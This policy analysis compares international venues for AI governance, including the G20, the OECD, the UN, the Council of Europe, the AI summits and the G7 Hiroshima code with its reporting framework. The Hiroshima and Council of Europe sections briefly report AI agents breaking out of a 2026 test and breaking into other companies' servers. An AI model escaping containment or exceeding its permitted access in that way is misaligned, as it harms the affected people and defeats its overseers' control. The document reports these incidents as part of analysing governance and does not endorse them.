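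The G20's early work on digital policy shows how much depends on which country holds the presidency. In a statement from Tsukuba, Japan, G20 ministers recalled that China had started the discussion in 2016 (G20, 2019). Germany set up the first meeting of digital ministers in 2017, and Argentina concentrated on digital government and the gender gap in 2018. Japan then added AI to the statement, along with "Society 5.0", its government's slogan for a human-centred future. Each presidency kept part of what it had inherited, although it was not required to.

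The chair also decides who else to invite. Japan's guests came from Singapore, Senegal, Estonia and elsewhere, and nine international organisations also attended, including the OECD, whose contribution the ministers acknowledged. The G20 has no staff of its own, so in effect it borrows staff from these organisations for as long as the presidency wants the help.

G20 members can approve a statement by consensus while disagreeing about parts of it. In the trade part of the same statement, "many members" affirmed the need for stronger rules on industrial subsidies. This wording implied that others disagreed, but it allowed everyone to approve the document. An AI text could record support for independent testing or incident reporting in the same way. Reluctant states would not have accepted the commitment, however, so the wording would help only if their participation was unnecessary.

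### One text in three venues

The AI principles of 2019 involved all three venues, which makes them the best available test of how these rules work in practice.

| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| G7 ministers discuss the governance of AI in Takamatsu | April 2016 | – |
| G7 ministers take it up again in Turin | September 2017 | 17 months |
| The OECD committee agrees to form an expert group | May 2018 | 8 months |
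| The OECD Council adopts the Recommendation | 22 May 2019 | 12 months |
| G20 ministers adopt the G20 AI Principles | 9 June 2019 | 18 days |
| G20 leaders welcome the principles in Osaka | 28–29 June 2019 | About 3 weeks |
| The OECD Council replaces the definition of an AI system | 8 November 2023 | 52 months |
| The OECD Council revises the principles | 3 May 2024 | 6 months |

Brookings calls the G7 meetings the catalyst for the OECD principles. The OECD's history of the principles begins with a forum it held in 2016 and a conference in 2017, and does not mention the G7. All seven G7 governments belong to the OECD, so the two accounts are compatible, but how much the G7 contributed is uncertain. At most, G7 ministers put the subject on the agenda, and the OECD drafted the principles.

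The G20 needed only 18 days because it could copy a finished text, which 13 of its 19 member countries had just accepted at the OECD. The June meeting extended the principles to the other six: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Fewer than six states have since joined through the OECD's open invitation.

#### What the G20 kept and what it dropped

The G20 kept the OECD's five principles almost word for word. They cover inclusive growth, human-centred values, transparency, safety and accountability. The G20 also kept the reference to "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values", though one might have expected some member governments to resist it.

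The commitment attached to the OECD principles changed when the G20 took them up. In May 2019, the OECD Council recommended that adherents "promote and implement" the principles in the first section of its text and implement the recommendations to governments in the second. In its annex, the G20 (2019) "supports" the first section but only "takes note of" the second, which in diplomatic usage means acknowledging it without endorsing it.

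The difference matters because most of the first section covers what the organisations that build and use AI should do, while the second covers what governments should do, such as funding research, reviewing their regulations, helping displaced workers and cooperating on standards. G20 ministers therefore supported the principles for AI developers and users but only acknowledged the list of tasks for their own governments. They also described the principles as non-binding.

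The G20 annex also omits the OECD text's definitions, so it refers to "AI actors" without explaining who they are. It leaves out the instruction to monitor implementation and report on it as well. The G20 could hardly have kept that instruction unchanged, since it has no committee with permanent staff to carry it out, but the ministers did not assign the task to anyone else.

The G20 made a firmer commitment in 2020, under Saudi Arabia's presidency, than it had in 2019. Digital ministers supported both sections and attached examples of national policies. Each also committed to advance the principles "in accordance with national priorities", according to the text republished in Eye of Riyadh's *G20 digital economy ministers agree to realize digital technologies*. That qualification allows a government to do nothing if AI safety is not one of its priorities.

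#### What the OECD changed in 2023 and 2024

The OECD can amend a text quickly once its members agree. Its digital policy committee approved a new definition of an AI system on 16 October 2023, and the Council adopted it 23 days later. The old definition covered systems that pursue "human-defined objectives". The new one covers explicit or implicit objectives, includes systems that generate content and recognises that some systems continue to adapt after deployment. This matters for AI agents because the old definition fits poorly with a system that pursues an aim nobody gave it.

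The wider revision of May 2024 added provisions on misinformation, deliberate misuse and environmental sustainability. The most important addition for advanced AI is that mechanisms should be in place, "as appropriate", to let people override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. This is close to Burnham's principle that humans must always retain control, but the qualifier "as appropriate" makes it weaker.

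The G20's 2019 annex mentions "capacity for human determination" as one possible safeguard, but it has no provision for shutting a system down. The annex reproduces the OECD principles as they stood in 2019, so the OECD's later changes do not apply to it automatically. To bring China or India up to the newer wording, the G20 would have to negotiate again, and members could reopen sentences they accepted in 2019.

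### Whether the members meant it

China and Russia supported principles under which AI actors should respect democratic values. They may have accepted the phrase because the text was non-binding and so committed them to little. They may also have interpreted "democratic values" in their own way, since the annex does not define the term. Their approval does not show which explanation is right, because governments approve a text in the same way whether they are sincere or indifferent.

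The same doubt applies to democracies. The United States accepted the principles in both venues and then proposed them as the foundation for the Global Partnership on AI, which it had joined partly to isolate China. Washington may also have believed in the principles, but its motive shows that a government can support an AI text for reasons that have little to do with AI safety, and those reasons may disappear when its foreign policy changes.

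There is some evidence that the OECD text had an effect. According to the OECD, the EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the UN all use its definition of an AI system or its account of a system's life cycle in their laws or guidance. The OECD is describing its own influence, but readers can check the claim against the texts. A common definition helps governments compare rules and saves companies some legal work. It is also among the easiest things to adopt, because it leaves a state free to regulate as much or as little as it likes.

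One can judge whether governments meant more than this by the agreement's depth, meaning how far it led them to depart from what they would have done without it. Downs and colleagues would expect little depth, since the text required little and nobody enforced it.

### The three venues side by side

The 2019 route suits an agreement on shared principles. Governments with similar views can draft the text at the OECD, which has experts and staff, and then take it to the G20 to bring in China. The route is less promising for incident reporting or common testing, because such an agreement consists largely of definitions, duties for governments and follow-up, the parts that the G20 weakened or dropped. A presidency that wanted to keep them would have to persuade every G20 member to accept them, or leave them with the OECD and find another way to include China.

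| Feature | OECD | G7 | G20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding text | Convention of 1960 | None | None |
| Membership | 38 states, including the United States but not China or Russia; others can adhere to a Recommendation | Seven democracies, including the United States; the EU attends | 19 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, plus the EU and the African Union |
| Decision rule | Mutual agreement, but a member can abstain and let the others proceed | Consensus by custom | Consensus by custom; a text may record what only "many members" support |
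| Secretariat | Permanent staff and committees | None; the presidency runs the work | None; the presidency runs the work with help from bodies such as the OECD |
| Speed on the AI principles | 12 months from the decision to form an expert group to adoption; almost five years to the main revision | Discussed AI in 2016 and 2017, and the OECD drafted the text | 18 days to adopt principles that the OECD had written |
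| Role of companies | Seats in expert groups and access to committees, but no vote | By invitation or through business groups | By invitation or through business groups |
| Available instruments | Recommendations, binding Decisions and treaties | Political statements and voluntary codes, such as the Hiroshima code | Political statements and non-binding principles |

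## The rules of the UN and other venues

Governments that want an alternative to the OECD, the G7 and the G20 can choose among the UN, the Council of Europe, a series of AI summits, a network of AI safety institutes and the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The UN has by far the widest membership, with 193 states, but how much it can do depends on which of its bodies makes the decision.

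### How the UN votes

Each state has one vote in the UN General Assembly, and none has a veto. Under the UN Charter, "important questions" need a two-thirds majority of the states present and voting, while other questions need a simple majority. The Assembly can pass a resolution on AI over American or Chinese objections, but the resolution would only be a recommendation. The Assembly can also launch treaty negotiations and adopt the text by a vote, though the treaty binds only the states that ratify it.

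The sponsors won the November 2026 committee vote on AI governance by 79 to 57. Their 58% of the votes cast was enough in a committee, but it would fall short if the full Assembly treated the subject as an important question. The sponsors would then need 91 of those 136 votes, so they would have to win over 12 opponents.

The Security Council can bind every UN member, including those without a seat on it. A resolution needs nine of its 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it. The Council has occasionally used its power to bind members to make general rules. In 2004, for instance, it required all states to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists.

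In principle the Council could impose a similar duty to report serious AI incidents. The United States and China could each veto the resolution, so the Council could not be used to bypass either of them. But if the two had already agreed on a limit, a Council resolution could extend it to every other state at once. That would help prevent developers from avoiding the limit by moving to a third country.

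### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN's two permanent bodies on AI originate in the Global Digital Compact, a nonbinding text that member states adopted in September 2024. The General Assembly created them by resolution in August 2025 and limited their work to civilian AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched one of them, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the following month. In his speech, he described it as a complement to the work of the OECD and the G7 (United Nations, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*).

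The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. It publishes an annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, but does not prescribe policy. The UN General Assembly appointed the members from the secretary-general's list on 12 February 2026, after the United States asked for a recorded vote, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. In the G20, one determined member could have blocked the appointments.

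The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual UN meeting of governments, companies, academics and campaigners. It first met in Geneva in July 2026, with the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs, and will next meet in New York in May 2027. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes the meeting's purpose as discussing cooperation and sharing best practices. The Dialogue has no power to adopt rules, so companies can speak there without gaining a vote on anything, and governments can attend without risking a commitment.

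The Dialogue reaches governments that other venues miss. Guterres said 111 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in an AI debate before, the Berliner Zeitung reported in *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. But these governments may not share the priorities of AI safety advocates. In the consultation before the meeting, governments ranked capacity-building (help with computing power, skills and institutions) first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

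High-income countries have about 500 teams that can respond to AI incidents, while low-income countries have six, according to UN figures in Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”*. A government with no such team could do little with another country's incident report. Most UN members would have few reasons to support an agreement that offered only restrictions, so its sponsors would probably have to fund some capacity-building as well.

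### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

Some UN-backed talks take place outside the General Assembly, under their own rules. Negotiations on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus.

On 21 November 2026, its members ended a week of talks in Geneva by agreeing to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to start in 2026, and Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed this. Campaigners noted that most countries supported work towards a treaty. According to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), advocacy groups blamed the outcome largely on Russia and also accused the United States of blocking stronger language.

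Much the same thing had happened in December 2021. The convention's members sent the subject back to an expert group, and Switzerland complained that some countries were abusing the consensus rule to block changes, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. Campaigners called the convention a dead end and suggested that willing states first agree among themselves and then pressure the others, but five years later the talks are still in the same forum.

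This is weaker evidence about civilian AI than it may appear, because major military powers have a direct interest in keeping these weapons, whereas no government wants its developers' AI agents to escape. But limits on training advanced models would also affect military power, and the same states could veto those limits in a forum that decides by consensus.

The supporters could take the subject to the General Assembly and try to adopt a treaty there by vote. That would produce a text, but the states that develop the weapons would not sign it.

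### Guterres's call for a framework

Two days after the Geneva talks ended, the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres called on governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, "within the next year", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. By the end of the day he was asking member states only to "begin discussions" on such a framework, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

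The Berliner Zeitung reports that Guterres's proposed framework includes independent checks on advanced models, cross-border reporting of serious incidents, and common work on safety tests, standards and transparency. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) explains that he preferred national systems that work together through comparable assessments and shared terminology, rather than a single worldwide rulebook. His framework would therefore combine information-sharing with common testing, without limiting development.

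Its political support is much less clear. The hosts' closing declaration is an appeal without firm funding, and it names no donors for a proposed capacity-building fund of about $3 billion. The Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push. A one-year deadline would fall in November 2027, the month of the G20 summit in Manchester, so the same diplomats may have to draft two overlapping texts.

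### The Council of Europe's convention

The Framework Convention on AI is the closest existing agreement to a general AI treaty. The Council of Europe's 46 member states negotiated it with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan. Companies and campaigners could attend the main committee as observers, but the states moved the drafting into a closed group.

The text the Council of Europe adopted on 17 May 2024 covers AI systems throughout their life cycle where they could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Its parties must assess and reduce risks, and adopt measures for transparency, accountability and remedies. Each party must also judge for itself whether any uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban.

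The convention's duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies that act on their behalf. For all other companies, each party must declare whether it will apply them directly or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. The convention does not say how strict those measures have to be. A government could plausibly argue that official guidance and a voluntary code were enough, so two parties could treat their frontier developers very differently.

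Three exemptions narrow the convention's scope further. It does not cover national defence. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security, although those activities must still respect international law. Research and development on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

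The last exemption matters because the incidents of summer 2026 happened during tests. If an agent under test opened people's private files, the convention would probably cover the test under the exception for harmful testing. If the agent only broke into a company's servers and took no personal data, a government could argue that the convention did not cover the test. Diplomats settled this wording two years before the break-ins, when they had more reason to assume that laboratory tests were safe.

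Parties have to report to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. There are no inspectors and no court, and parties are expected to settle disputes by talking.

Nine states, including Britain, the United States, Israel and Norway, signed the convention along with the EU on the day it opened in September 2024. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine followed in 2025. Ratifications, of which it needs five, have come much more slowly. The European Commission's *ANNEXES to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) reached the EU's governments on 3 June 2025, and the EU ratified in May 2026, so even this willing party needed more than 11 months.

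The convention was not in force in mid-2026, and it will take effect only after a further three months have passed since the last required ratification. If that ratification arrived on 4 December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

China took no part in negotiating the convention. Once the convention is in force, a state that did not help negotiate it can join only by invitation, with the consent of every existing party. The convention is therefore a poor route to an agreement with China.

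### The AI summits

The AI summits have no founding text, members or staff. The host chooses the name, the agenda and the guests, and drafts the declaration. Each government then decides whether to sign, so one government's refusal does not block the declaration.

Britain used this freedom in 2023 to hold a narrow meeting on the dangers of the most capable models. It announced the summit in June and invited China. At Bletchley Park on 1 November, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to identify risks together but accepted no specific duties.

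Later hosts wanted other things, as the titles of their meetings show.

| Summit | Official name | What the host emphasised |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Risks from the most capable models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Investment, public-interest AI and sustainability |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Development, access and economic benefits |

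Safety was still central at the Seoul summit, where companies also made their own pledges. For the Paris summit, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, announced €109 billion of private investment in AI in France. Britain and the United States declined to sign the Paris declaration. In New Delhi, the Indian government organised the agenda around "people, planet and progress" and also publicised investment pledges. Switzerland will host the next summit, in Geneva, and can change the emphasis again.

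The drift towards investment came partly from wider participation, since India and many developing countries had limited interest in a meeting about models they do not build. It also shows that a host cannot commit later hosts to its agenda. The parts of the Bletchley agenda that lasted were those taken on by people or institutions with a continuing role. Scientists led by Yoshua Bengio kept publishing the international report on AI safety that the Bletchley governments had commissioned, and the new safety institutes in Britain and the United States began to work together.

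### The network of AI safety institutes

Ten members launched the institutes' network in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China is not a member. The network's members compare methods and run joint tests, but they don't use it to negotiate treaties. The first joint test was on a Meta model, and later tests covered AI agents.

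This technical work is slow, and diplomats could not do it for the institutes. Two laboratories can get different results from the same model if they word the questions differently or give the model different tools. Until the institutes settle such details, governments have little basis for accepting one another's results, and an agreement on common testing would have nothing precise to refer to.

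The institutes depend on frontier developers for access to unreleased models, mostly under voluntary arrangements. A company that disliked the network's methods could refuse to cooperate unless national law required it to. The institutes also follow their own governments' priorities. Britain and the United States removed "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025, and by the end of that year the network had been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The testing continued under the new name, which suggests that a technical venue can survive a political change that would end a declaration. This is partly because governments have to promise very little to take part.

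### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI organisation on 26 July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories included ten African and 12 Asian countries, as well as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*.

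Supercar Blondie mostly covers cars and gadgets, but the full list of founders in its article *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* matches Reuters' regional count. The founders include five of the G20's 19 countries (Brazil, China, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa) and no member of the G7. Kenya is the only founder that also helped to launch the institutes' network.

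#### Membership, tasks and voting

The organisation is open to all sovereign states, according to *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*. Seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, signed on 31 July (Fudan University, 2026). Georgia had also signed the Council of Europe's convention, so a state can sign both.

The World AI Cooperation Organisation had 38 founding members by 9 November, according to a Chinese foreign ministry briefing (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). China's legislature had approved the agreement establishing it three days earlier (NPC Standing Committee, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). The ministry said China was the first member to ratify the agreement. It also said it was still working to bring the organisation into operation.

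The official summary in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes "beneficial, safe and fair" AI. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists the body's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems interoperable and supporting open-source development. China has added practical cooperation and capacity-building for developing countries, but none of the body's listed tasks requires inspecting developers or limiting models.

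The summary gives no voting rule. A July 2025 commentary on the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) claimed that companies would have voting rights and that membership would have several tiers, but it appeared a year before the signing and is poor evidence of what the members agreed. The missing rule matters to any government thinking of joining. If each member has one vote, a coalition of developing countries could outvote China, whereas under consensus China could block any decision it disliked. The host may also gain influence through the budget and the choice of staff, whatever the voting rule.

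Guterres attended the signing and told the conference in Shanghai that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His presence gave the organisation some standing, but it is not a UN agency. Its membership hardly overlaps with the OECD's, and an agreement among its members would leave out the United States, just as an OECD agreement would leave out China.

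### How the venues compare

| Venue | Membership | Decision rule | Staff | Role of companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | 193 states | Simple majority, or two-thirds on important questions | Permanent | Can speak at the Dialogue; no vote |
| UN Security Council | 15 states, whose decisions can bind all 193 | Nine votes and no veto | Permanent | No formal role |
| Council of Europe convention | Open to 46 member states, the EU and the outsiders that negotiated it; others by invitation | Each state decides whether to ratify | Permanent | Observers, but outside the drafting group |
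| AI summits | Whoever the host invites | Each government decides whether to sign | The host's officials | Attend as guests and can make their own pledges |
| Institutes' network | Ten founding members, including the United States but not China | Informal agreement | The institutes' own staff | Provide models for testing |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members, including China but not the United States | Absent from China's official summary | Planned for Shanghai | Unclear |

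### Are universal venues slow?

Universal venues have a mixed record on speed, although diplomats often describe them as legitimate but slow. The next table shows the number of months from the decision or proposal that started each process to the adoption or signing of a text.

| Text | States involved | Start | Text | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 and the EU | June 2023 | November 2023 | 5 months |
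| UN resolution on the panel and the Dialogue | 193 | September 2024 | August 2025 | 11 months |
| OECD Recommendation on AI | 42 | May 2018 | May 2019 | 12 months |
| World AI Cooperation Organization agreement | 29 | July 2025 | July 2026 | 12 months |
| UNESCO Recommendation on AI ethics | 193 | November 2019 | November 2021 | 24 months |
| Council of Europe convention | 57 and the EU | April 2022 (first meeting) | May 2024 | 25 months |
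| Autonomous weapons accord | 128 | November 2013 | None | 13 years so far |

The UN resolution took about as long as the OECD Recommendation, although it involved more than four times as many states. The Shanghai agreement created an organisation in the same time, which was possible because states that disliked the plan stayed away. The Council of Europe, with far fewer states than UNESCO, needed slightly longer for its text. These cases do not suggest that the number of states alone causes delay, though seven cases with different starting points can't settle the question.

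The content of a text and the decision rule seem to matter more. The UN resolution created a panel and a meeting, and required no government to change its policy. Talks on autonomous weapons are about restricting something that powerful states want to keep, and any one of those states can stop the talks. An agreement on incident reporting might move as quickly as the resolution did if it went through the General Assembly and required little of governments at first.

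Carrying out an agreed text can also take months or years. The Assembly needed almost six more months to appoint its panel, and the Dialogue first met 22 months after the Compact. The Council of Europe finished its treaty in May 2024 and has waited more than two years for the ratifications needed to bring it into force. The Bletchley Declaration was the quickest to take effect, doing so as soon as governments endorsed it, but it required nothing further of them.

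The claim about legitimacy is sounder, because a rule is easier to defend in countries that had a say in it, and the UN gave 111 countries their first say on AI. But legitimacy among most countries does not guarantee that the states with frontier developers will comply. The United States, for example, is unlikely to change how it supervises OpenAI at the request of 79 other governments.

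## The G7's Hiroshima Process as a case study

The Hiroshima AI Process is the G7's attempt to guide frontier developers without a law or treaty. The seven governments agreed on a voluntary code in 2023, dozens of others have since declared their support, and companies began publishing reports on their own practices in 2025. The process has now run under four G7 presidencies, long enough to trace it from the leaders' first request through to the companies' reports.

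### From a summit request to a code

G7 leaders met in Hiroshima in May 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT, and told their ministers to work out a common approach to advanced AI. The OECD published a background report on generative AI in September. On 30 October, the leaders issued eleven guiding principles for organisations that develop advanced AI and a code of conduct with more detailed advice on each principle. On 1 December, ministers added broader principles for everyone who builds or uses AI, as the advocacy group CAIDP records in *Hiroshima AI Process*, and the leaders then endorsed the whole package.

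The code took a little over five months, about as long as the Bletchley Declaration, which came out two days later. The drafters could work quickly partly because they had little to invent. Habuka and Socol de la Osa write in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* that the code builds on policies G7 members already had and matches them closely. The American developer Inflection AI, in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct for developing advanced AI*, praised the code for building on promises that companies had made at the White House in July and extending them beyond the United States.

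Spreading existing practice to more companies and countries is a real benefit. But it gives little reason to think the leading developers did anything new, and Downs and colleagues would predict high compliance with a text like this whether or not it changed anyone's behaviour.

### How much the code leaves to companies

The table groups the eleven actions in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* by subject.

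| Actions | Subject | Key wording | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Testing before release, and watching for misuse afterwards | "Take appropriate measures"; "encouraged to consider" | Which tests to run, and what result is good enough |
| 3, 4 and 5 | Publishing reports, sharing information on incidents, and disclosing risk policies | "Publicly report"; "work towards"; "where feasible" | What counts as an incident, whom to tell and when |
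| 6 and 7 | Protecting models from theft, and marking AI-generated content | "Invest in and implement"; "where technically feasible" | How much security to buy, and which content to mark |
| 8 and 9 | Safety research, and AI for problems such as climate and health | "Prioritize" | How much to spend, and on what |
| 10 and 11 | Technical standards, data quality, privacy and copyright | "Encouraged to contribute"; "appropriate safeguards" | Which standards to use, and how to protect data |

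The document mostly lists what companies "should" do or "are encouraged" to do. They "commit" to only a few things, such as devoting attention to a list of risks, funding safety research and having a process for managing security vulnerabilities. The word "appropriate" occurs more than 30 times in eight pages, while "must" occurs once, in a sentence about duties that states already have under human rights law.

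The Hiroshima code of conduct covers much of what went wrong in 2026. Its list of risks includes offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves and the effects of giving AI systems tools. It also called for testing to "take place in secure environments" almost three years before OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026. But it sets no level of security for a model of a given capability, so a developer whose test environment failed could still argue that its precautions had seemed appropriate at the time.

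The code is just as open-ended on incident reporting. Under the fourth action, developers should work towards sharing information on security risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The code does not define an incident, set a deadline for reporting or designate who should receive reports.

The code comes closest to limiting development in its introduction, which states that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". A strict reader could take this as a reason to stop training a dangerous model. In practice, though, the developer judges whether its own risks are substantial, and the code sets no threshold that others could use to check that judgement.

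The G7 presented the code as provisional. Companies were to follow it while governments developed "more enduring and/or detailed" approaches. Each jurisdiction could apply the code in its own way. The governments also promised to propose monitoring tools and gave that job to the OECD.

### From the code to a questionnaire

G7 ministers meeting in Trento in March 2024 committed to monitoring how companies applied the code. A G7 working group then asked the OECD to develop a way to do this, according to the Italian presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024). The OECD tested a draft questionnaire that summer with 20 organisations in ten countries. It opened the final version on 7 February 2025, 15 months after the leaders issued the code.

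The questionnaire has 39 questions in seven sections, as Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, explain in an independent study of the first round. (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process.) The sections cover:

- how the organisation identifies and evaluates risks;
- how it manages them and protects information;
- what it publishes about its systems;
- how it governs itself and handles incidents;
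- how it tells users that content comes from AI;
- what safety research it funds;
- how it tries to benefit society.

There is no page limit, and a company may describe a single model, its general policies or both.

These questions are mainly about how a company is organised. A yearly description of how a developer handles incidents is very different from a prompt report of an incident. If a developer filed in June and its AI agents broke into another company's servers in July, its next regular report would be due 11 months after the break-in.

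The OECD accepts reports from organisations based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has accepted the OECD's AI Recommendation. Companies in India and Brazil therefore qualify, but those in China do not. China could make its developers eligible by accepting the Recommendation, an option it has had since 2019.

Each organisation attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff then check that the organisation comes from an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. They "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions", although they may privately ask for supporting information. The OECD publishes the reports in full and displays each organisation's name and logo, with a warning that the listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.

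The OECD can remove an organisation from the online list if it fails to file for more than a year, if it ignores a follow-up request, or if "it is found" that the organisation acted out of line with its own report. The rules do not specify who would make that finding. Since OECD staff do not examine the substance of the reports, the evidence would probably have to come from a regulator, a journalist or a whistle-blower.

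### Who filed in the first round

The OECD published the first reports in spring 2025 and listed 19 organisations in *A milestone in international AI transparency*. The list included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Meta, xAI, Amazon or the French developer Mistral. Amazon had pledged to take part in this round, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*.

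By late November, the number of organisations that had filed reports had risen to 24. By Bogen and colleagues' count, Japanese organisations had filed nine of these and American ones seven. Canada and Germany accounted for two apiece, and the other four came from South Korea, Romania, Israel and Denmark. None was French, so Mistral had still not filed. The OECD's figures for the round vary because reports kept arriving. Its published analysis covers 20, while a later page, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, gives 25.

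The total is a poor measure of how much of frontier AI the reports cover. One of the 24 came from Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, and three came from firms with fewer than ten employees. Bogen and colleagues found that TELUS Digital marked several sections "not applicable" because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. Governments would have learned more about advanced AI from a report by xAI or Meta than from several of these combined, but the OECD could only invite those companies to file.

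### What the answers contained

When it announced the results, the OECD (2025) wrote that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The findings summarised in its *G7 AI transparency reporting* are more mixed. Larger technology firms concentrated on risks to society as a whole and had more advanced methods of evaluation. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which extra safeguards apply. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but only the larger firms were trying out technical methods such as watermarks. Companies often worked with academics and governments, and less often with civil society.

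All of this is what companies reported about themselves. Bogen and colleagues reviewed the 24 reports and judged most answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Most organisations did not clearly separate their current practices from their plans. They described programmes for attacking their own models to find weaknesses, but rarely gave error rates or test scores that would show whether the programmes worked.

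The questions contributed to this, because many asked whether an organisation did something without asking how. On privacy, for example, companies reported having policies but gave little detail on how they kept personal information out of a model's answers. The reports also varied in length, from 9 to 60 pages, and in scope. Thirteen covered company-wide practice, ten also gave details of specific models, and one concentrated on models. As a result, a reader could seldom compare two companies on the same point.

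Some of the developers with the most to disclose gave the least detail, linking to safety policies and model documentation on their own websites instead of answering in full. Bogen and colleagues point out that a company can later change or delete those pages, which makes it hard to track its practices over time. Reports that rely on these links also add little to what the public could already read.

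One obvious remedy is to rank the reports, and the OECD designed the framework partly so that readers could compare developers. But participants "strongly object" to any ranking, arguing that it would penalise honesty and deter others from filing. Filers raised the same objection when researchers at the University of Tokyo proposed a scoring system to them. The companies have a point, because when nobody checks the answers, a firm that admits a weakness looks worse than one that conceals it. But if nobody compares the reports, a careful developer gains little reputation by filing one. Outside verification would ease both problems by exposing firms that conceal weaknesses.

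It is unclear who reads the reports. Business customers could use them to choose a supplier, and researchers or officials could use them to see what is normal in the industry. Bogen and colleagues received 110 responses to a survey of the AI community, and about half the respondents knew of the framework but not in detail. People who answer a survey on AI governance probably know more about such schemes than most potential customers.

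The best evidence that reporting changed anything comes from the companies. Several told the OECD that preparing a report had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication among their technical, legal and executive teams. The benefit is modest and self-reported, but plausible, because preparing a report requires someone to find out what the company does about risk.

### Version 2.0

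Later presidencies continued the process but widened its purpose. Under Canada in 2025, G7 leaders made it part of a plan to encourage businesses to adopt AI. That December, ministers asked the OECD to make the published reports easier to understand. The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework in Paris on 28 May 2026, during France's presidency.

The new version has a simpler format and separates model developers from companies that build or use applications, according to the OECD (2026). It also takes account of AI agents. The OECD's (2026) press release emphasizes small and medium-sized enterprises and describes the revisions as extending the framework "beyond large model developers". Under the *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff still do not assess the substance of what companies submit.

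More than 50 organisations had pledged to file under version 2.0 when it opened. The list included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, the Canadian developer Cohere and RATP, which runs the Paris metro, but not Google, Anthropic, Meta or xAI. Google and Anthropic had not necessarily withdrawn, since both had filed in the first round and Anthropic still described itself in March as reporting through the framework. Amazon's earlier pledge is a reason not to count the new pledges as reports. The OECD set a cut-off of 1 September for its next review, and in July its page still gave only the total for the first round.

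### The Friends Group

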